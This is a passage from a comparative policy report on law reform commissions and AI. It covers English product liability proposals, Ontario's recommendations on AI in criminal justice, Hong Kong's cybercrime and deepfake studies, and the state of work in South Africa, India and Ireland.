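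She would still need to show that the program was defective. The developer could blame the treadmill's motor or a faulty heart-rate sensor, and she would have no access to the program's records. The commission therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect. Where it applied, the court would assume that the program was defective unless the developer proved otherwise. The commission also proposes a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, which would presumably divide the loss when neither side could establish what happened. The presumption is probably the most important proposal for AI. Without it, claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would need to prove a defect in a system that even its developer may not understand.

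The commission would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. One protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers of opaque systems are likely to rely on it. If courts interpret it broadly, it could bring back the arguments about foreseeability that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

Other proposals would widen what people can claim for. They could claim for lost data, such as files that a fault wiped from a phone, and for damage to property they use both privately and for work. The commission also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm. Claims under the Act currently expire ten years after the producer supplied the product. The commission would restart that period whenever a producer substantially modified the product, which suits software because developers may rebuild it several times.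 For latent harm, such as an illness that takes decades to appear, the limit would be 25 years.

A drawback of the proposals is that a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still have to pay. Large companies can insure against this and spread the expense across their customers, but small developers may find that difficult. The Law Commission argues that clearer law would help businesses manage the risk, and uncertainty does make insurance harder to buy. British companies that sell in the European Union will soon face similar rules anyway. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the EU's new directive covers software and AI, and that member states must bring it into national law by December 2026. The proposal to treat the design features of social media and other online platforms as products may prove more contentious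 than any of the proposals about AI.

If Parliament adopted all of this, it would fill only some of the gaps that the discussion paper identifies. The changes would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased system, since losing a job offer is neither an injury nor damage to property. The company whose AI system gave investors false information would still have a defence to the criminal charge.

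The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, two weeks after Edward Pepperall succeeds Fraser as chair. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects the final report in October 2027. In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and that work will build on the commission's review (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

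### Ontario's report on criminal justice

The Law Commission of Ontario published its final recommendations in *AI in Criminal Justice* on 22 October 2026. Ryan Fritsch, a staff lawyer at the commission, led the project and wrote the report with Nye Thomas, the executive director. Neha Chugh had chaired the board for five months when the report came out. The commission had released research papers in April 2025 and invited submissions until July. Fritsch had hoped to finish by late 2025 or early 2026, according to Law360 Canada's *Law Commission of Ontario seeking answers on use of AI*, so the report was at least six months late.

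Fritsch and Thomas wrote that, to date, "no Canadian government has enacted laws or regulations" on AI in policing or criminal courts (quoted in So, 2026, *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice*). They accepted that AI can improve investigations and make proceedings fairer and more efficient. But they wrote that predictive policing, facial recognition and generative AI have proven risks to human rights, privacy and criminal procedure, and that racialized and low-income communities bear the worst of them.

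The Law Commission of Ontario reports broad agreement among the people it consulted that the justice system needs clear legal standards, meaningful oversight and safeguards. This is an achievement, given that its advisory committee included Toronto's police service, prosecutors, court officials, academics and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. However, agreeing on the need for oversight is easier than agreeing on what to forbid. A police officer and a defence lawyer may both want clear standards for facial recognition and still disagree about whether police should use it to scan a crowd.

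**Ontario's 29 recommendations**

| Numbers | Subject | Who would have to act | Legislation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A framework for responsible AI in criminal justice | Ontario government | Could begin as policy |
| 4–9 | A provincial statute on criminal justice AI | Ontario government and legislature | Yes |
| 10–15 | Risk categories and ways to reduce risk | Ontario government | Yes, to make the categories binding |
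| 16–20 | Public AI registry, risk assessments, procurement rules and a supervisory body | Ontario government; existing police oversight bodies in the interim | Largely |
| 21–24 | Rules for AI evidence | Federal and provincial governments, rules committees | Probably, in part federal |
| 25–29 | Access to justice and staff capacity | Ministry of the Attorney General, Legal Aid Ontario | Mostly money and training |

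Ontario could create the statute by amending its Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act 2024 or by passing complementary laws. A preamble would subject AI systems to a precautionary principle, which broadly means taking care before harm is certain. Preambles guide judges' interpretation but rarely create enforceable duties, so the mandatory risk categories and reporting requirements would probably have more effect. Information about police use of AI would go to the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which would report publicly on it every year.

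Ontario's commission wants statutory rules, whereas Victoria's commission preferred guidelines, partly to protect judicial independence. Ontario's commission also wants guarantees of that independence, but its report covers the police as well, who can search and arrest people and could relax any guidelines they wrote for themselves.

Ontario cannot reform the evidence rules alone, because criminal procedure in Canada is a federal matter. The commission therefore recommends a joint federal-provincial committee to propose basic safeguards. These could matter a great deal to someone arrested after a facial recognition match, whose defence would want to know how often the system is wrong, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and what other candidates it returned. In *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that the English discussion paper describes, an offender unsuccessfully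 challenged a sentence that rested partly on a computer's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The method used to produce the estimate was a trade secret.

A right to challenge AI evidence is of little use to a defendant who cannot afford an expert. The commission asks the Ministry of the Attorney General to give Legal Aid Ontario more money for such cases. It also wants Legal Aid Ontario to set up a centre to train defence lawyers, research AI issues and support test cases. Legal Aid Ontario staff helped write the project's research papers and sat on its advisory committee, so they had an interest in this recommendation. They also know better than most people what a defence costs. The province could fund the centre without waiting for a statute.

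## Hong Kong, South Africa, India and Ireland: what has and has not been opened

Hong Kong's commission is studying crimes that people commit with AI but has not yet consulted the public. South Africa's justice minister said in 2025 that her department was working with the country's commission on how AI affects the law, though no formal project seems to have followed. The Indian and Irish commissions had no known AI project as of 5 December 2026, and other public bodies in both countries are writing the rules on AI.

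### From hacking to deepfakes in Hong Kong

A sub-committee under Derek Chan, a senior barrister, began studying cybercrime in January 2019, according to the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong. It dealt first with "cyber-dependent" crimes, such as breaking into a bank's server, which target computers or similar devices and which people can commit only by using such devices. It published preliminary proposals on these crimes in July 2022 and left for later "cyber-enabled" crimes, which are older offences, such as fraud, that technology makes easier. Most of the crimes people associate with AI, such as cloning someone's voice to trick their parents into sending money, are cyber-enabled.

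The commission's final report on cyber-dependent crimes, published on 9 January 2026, recommended a new statute with five offences: illegal access to programs or data, illegal interception of data, illegal interference with data, illegal interference with computer systems, and knowingly making available a device, program or data for a cyber-related crime. Hong Kong's existing offences are spread across two ordinances and some are outdated, according to *Cyber-crime legislation proposed* (2026), a government news report. All seven other jurisdictions the sub-committee studied had already legislated against the five crimes. The proposed maximum sentences are two years' imprisonment on summary conviction and 14 years on indictment, rising to life for interference that endangers life, such as tampering with railway signals.

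These offences would cover some uses of AI without mentioning it. Someone who used an AI system to break into a network would be guilty of illegal access, and a person who knowingly supplied a hacking program could be guilty of the fifth offence. But the offences would not cover a student who makes a fake pornographic image of a classmate on his own laptop, because he has not attacked anyone's computer.

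In 2025, a friend of a law student at the University of Hong Kong found 700 images on the student's laptop, including AI-generated pornographic images of 20 to 30 women. Publishing such images without consent is a crime in Hong Kong, but making and keeping them generally is not. Chris Tang, the security secretary, responded that the commission would look into whether the law should cover using AI to generate sexual images, as Lo reported in *Hong Kong may widen laws to cover use of AI*.

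Hong Kong's commission has yet to publish anything on AI crime. In March 2026, Li reported in *Hong Kong reviews cybercrime rules as AI offenses, deepfakes rise* that the sub-committee was examining whether existing laws deal adequately with crimes involving AI and planned to consult the public "in due course". The Hong Kong Government used the same phrase in July and said in September that the consultation would cover deepfake pornography and online fraud. The consultation does not seem to have opened by 2 December, when, according to 东方财富网's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026), Paul Lam told a university forum that the commission would study AI crime independently.

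The first part of the study took three and a half years from consultation paper to final report. At that pace, a consultation on the second part that opened in January 2027 would produce recommendations in mid-2030. The second part could go faster, since the sub-committee has already compared the laws of other jurisdictions and ministers are waiting for its advice. Even so, it is unlikely to finish before the present government's term ends in mid-2027.

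The Security Bureau's plans could change Hong Kong's law on deepfake pornography before the commission has proposed anything about it. On 7 July 2026 the government opened a one-month consultation on sexual offences, many of which follow English provisions from 1956. It based its plans on 72 recommendations in two earlier reports by the commission (*Views sought on sexual offence laws*, 2026). The plans go further than the commission had suggested (Ma, *Proposed sexual offences overhaul extensive but advocacy groups cite concerns*, 2026) and cover digital sexual images such as deepfakes (Lo, *Hong Kong consults on sex law reform over cult coercion*, 2026). In August the Hong Kong Government reported that some legislators had suggested a dedicated law on AI-generated content, which would draw on the experience of mainland China and other countries.

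### Lam's two roles

Lam has been much more active on AI as Secretary for Justice than as the commission's chairman. On 6 March 2026 he chaired the first meeting of a steering committee that oversees a government-wide review of legislation. Each policy bureau, Hong Kong's equivalent of a ministry, looks for gaps in the laws it administers and proposes ways to fill them, and Lam's department coordinates the work, according to *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026). By early November the bureaus had completed a first review of more than 600 laws, according to 星島日報's *法律周2026探討AI挑戰 林定國強調法律界須堅守以人為本與誠信原則* (2026).

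This is the closest any of these governments has come to the audit of the statute book that Mordecai Bromberg proposed for Australia. The first pass took at most eight months, probably because many bureaus worked at once, each on laws it already knew. But officials may be slow to find fault with laws they wrote and enforce, and the number of laws reviewed doesn't indicate how many need to change.

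**Who is studying AI and computer crime in Hong Kong, early December 2026**

| Subject | Body | Lam's role | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cyber-dependent crimes | Law Reform Commission | Chairman | Final report published; government considering it |
| Crimes using AI, including deepfake pornography and fraud | Law Reform Commission | Chairman | Under study; no consultation paper |
| Whether existing laws suit wider use of AI | Inter-departmental working group | Chairs its steering committee as Secretary for Justice | First review complete |
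| Children's use of social media and AI | Task group led by the Department of Justice | Secretary for Justice | Announced |
| Liability for accidents caused by AI products | Task group led by the Department of Justice | Secretary for Justice | Announced |
| Sexual offences, including deepfakes | Security Bureau | None directly | Consultation closed in August |

The last two subjects in Lam's department come from the September 2026 Policy Address, the Chief Executive's annual statement of plans. The address set out seven areas of AI risk for the Chief Secretary to coordinate, with a new AI commissioner to help the bureaus, according to *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026). The government will not start recruiting the commissioner until the second quarter of 2027, according to 陳's *林定國：法改會檢視AI色情及詐騙罪案法律* (2026).

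Lam's own statements have been fairly cautious. He said in June that the government might need legislation for harmful uses such as deepfake fraud, but that guidelines or public education would be enough in some other areas, according to 香港中通社's *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026). He was firmer on indecent AI images, at least where young people are the targets. 香港商報's *林定國：政府應為AI發展營造良好環境 研改善AI法律配套* (2026) reported that he said the law must be able to suppress them effectively. 星島日報 reported that in November he urged lawyers to put people first and keep their integrity as they adopt AI, and said the profession would have to change how it trains people. He spoke as a minister each time, and the commission has recommended none of this.

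In principle, Lam's double role should speed up reform. He knows what the commission is working on, so his officials can avoid duplicating it. The government has also promised to consider legislation in response to the commission's recommendations on AI crime. But the government's handling of the January report shows little sign of an advantage. It welcomed the report on the day of publication, and six months later was still studying it. It also said it wanted more comprehensive legislation that would take account of the sub-committee's later research, so the five hacking offences may have to wait for the proposals on AI. Lam cannot simply take the commission's proposals to his own department and draft a bill, because the Security Bureau has to follow up the report.

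The risk to independence is easier to see. At a government press conference in September, Lam presented the commission's study as part of the government's AI strategy and named it as one of three areas where his department had an important role, according to *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026). A listener could easily have taken the study for a government project. But it began more than three years before Lam took office, and a barrister leads the sub-committee, although its secretary is a government lawyer. No report of his remarks suggests that he has tried to influence the study's conclusions.

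Lam's position probably matters more for what the commission is not studying. He could ask the commission to study liability for AI products, but the government has given that question to a group led by his department. In England and Wales, an independent commission has published detailed provisional proposals on product liability that anyone can criticise. In Hong Kong, a government that wants wider use of AI will itself examine whether people injured by AI products have enough protection. Someone with an injury claim would have good reason to prefer the English arrangement, though the Hong Kong government may reach a sensible answer and could still consult the public.

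### South Africa's joint work

On 4 September 2025 Mmamoloko Kubayi, South Africa's justice minister, told a webinar that her department had begun working with the Law Reform Commission and other agencies to assess how AI would affect the country's laws. She said the work would help the department review its policies and legislation and suggest amendments, according to SAnews' *Justice department taps into AI to improve its work* (2025). South Africa had no national AI policy at the time, though a draft was on its way to cabinet.

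Most of her examples were about using AI, though. She wanted chatbots to answer questions for the Master's offices, which supervise deceased estates among other things, and software to spot signs of corruption. Her department had also decided to train investigators and prosecutors to use AI. She did not name a law that the joint work would examine.

Her deputy, Andries Nel, had been more specific two weeks earlier, when he opened a workshop at the commission. He called AI and quantum computing "epochal trends" that the workshop had to address. He said in *Deputy Minister Andries Nel* that law reform should update data protection, labour and intellectual property laws, and consider new legislation on accountability and liability for AI. These proposals would make a reasonable first draft of terms of reference, but Nel was giving a speech and did not refer the subject to the commission.

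Kubayi approves the commission's programme, so she was well placed to make the joint work a formal project, but there is no sign that she did. In *31 Years of Law Reform in South Africa*, a talk given in London in November 2025, South Africa's Chief Justice, Mandisa Maya, described the commission's notable current projects, which covered colonial and apartheid-era legislation, disability rights and mediation. The news items on the South African Law Reform Commission's home page in April 2026 concerned disability rights and criminal procedure. Neither is a full list of projects, and officials may be working on AI without publicity. But a listed project would normally lead to an issue paper or a discussion paper, so the public could see which laws the commission had in mind and comment on them. Chris Jafta, the chairperson, has made no known public statement on AI.

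Mpedi and Mutambara (2025), two academics at the University of Johannesburg, doubt that the commission is the right body for this work. *The case for a special commission on the 4IR and law reform* argues for a separate body on law and the fourth industrial revolution (4IR), a common term in South Africa for AI and related technologies. They praised the existing commission, but said it was built to study separate legal questions one at a time under an approved programme. They think new technology needs continuous monitoring and a mix of lawyers, technologists, ethicists and economists. The special commission would work alongside the existing one and anticipate problems, whereas legislators now tend to react to them.

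The commission's capacity is a fair concern. By Nel's count, it has submitted 95 reports to government since 1996, or about three a year across the whole of the law. At that rate, it would struggle to monitor AI as well. Its usual method also suits subjects that change little while lawyers study them.

However, their own account of the problem weakens the case for their solution. In 2020 a presidential commission on the fourth industrial revolution, itself a special body, called for South Africa to review its laws and legislate much faster. Mpedi and Mutambara complain that very little had happened five years later. That delay came after an expert body had given its advice, and the same could happen with a second one. The new body would also have to agree with the existing commission on who handles subjects that fall to both, such as AI evidence in criminal trials.

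Improving South Africa's existing commission would be cheaper than creating a new one. The government is reviewing the commission's founding Act and could use the review to bring in technologists and allow shorter projects. According to Maya, the commission has recommended changes to how its reports are published and tabled in Parliament. Those changes might speed up legislation more than a new commission would, because ministers find it harder to ignore a public report.

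### India and Ireland

The Law Commission of India was working on sentencing in late 2025. Its chairperson, Dinesh Maheshwari, led a committee meeting on a comprehensive sentencing policy on 30 October. He has made no known statement on AI as head of the commission.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology leads the government's work on AI. On 30 March 2026 the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology reported on AI in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*. The committee listed many ministries and agencies it had heard from, including the Department of Legal Affairs but not the Law Commission. It described India's approach to governing AI as "balanced" between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation.

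The budget is less balanced. The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion) over five years. Its "Safe & Trusted AI" branch, which pays for tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks, receives 20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent, while computing capacity receives 4,563 crore. The gap exaggerates the difference in effort, because writing rules costs far less than buying processors, but the programme's main purpose is almost certainly to develop AI rather than govern it.

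Other institutions are making rules for their own fields. In 2026 the Supreme Court produced draft rules for AI in courts, a subject that Victoria gave to its law reform commission. The Reserve Bank set up a committee in December 2024 to develop a framework for the ethical use of AI in finance. Neither institution has the job of deciding who should pay when, for example, a hospital's AI system injures a patient.

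Ireland's commission has no AI project, but its 2016 report on harmful communications led to a 2020 Act against sharing intimate images without consent. The Act covers images that only purport to show the victim, including deepfakes. Frank Clarke has made no known statement on AI as the commission's president.

The Irish government is dealing with AI through a 2026 bill under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's main rules apply directly in every member state, but national law has to name the authorities that will enforce them and set penalties for breaking them. The EU's new product liability directive also binds Ireland, so a person injured there by a defective AI program should be able to rely on strict liability for software, while England and Wales are still consulting on it. The AI Act leaves other questions to national law, including how an Irish court should treat AI evidence in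 a criminal trial.
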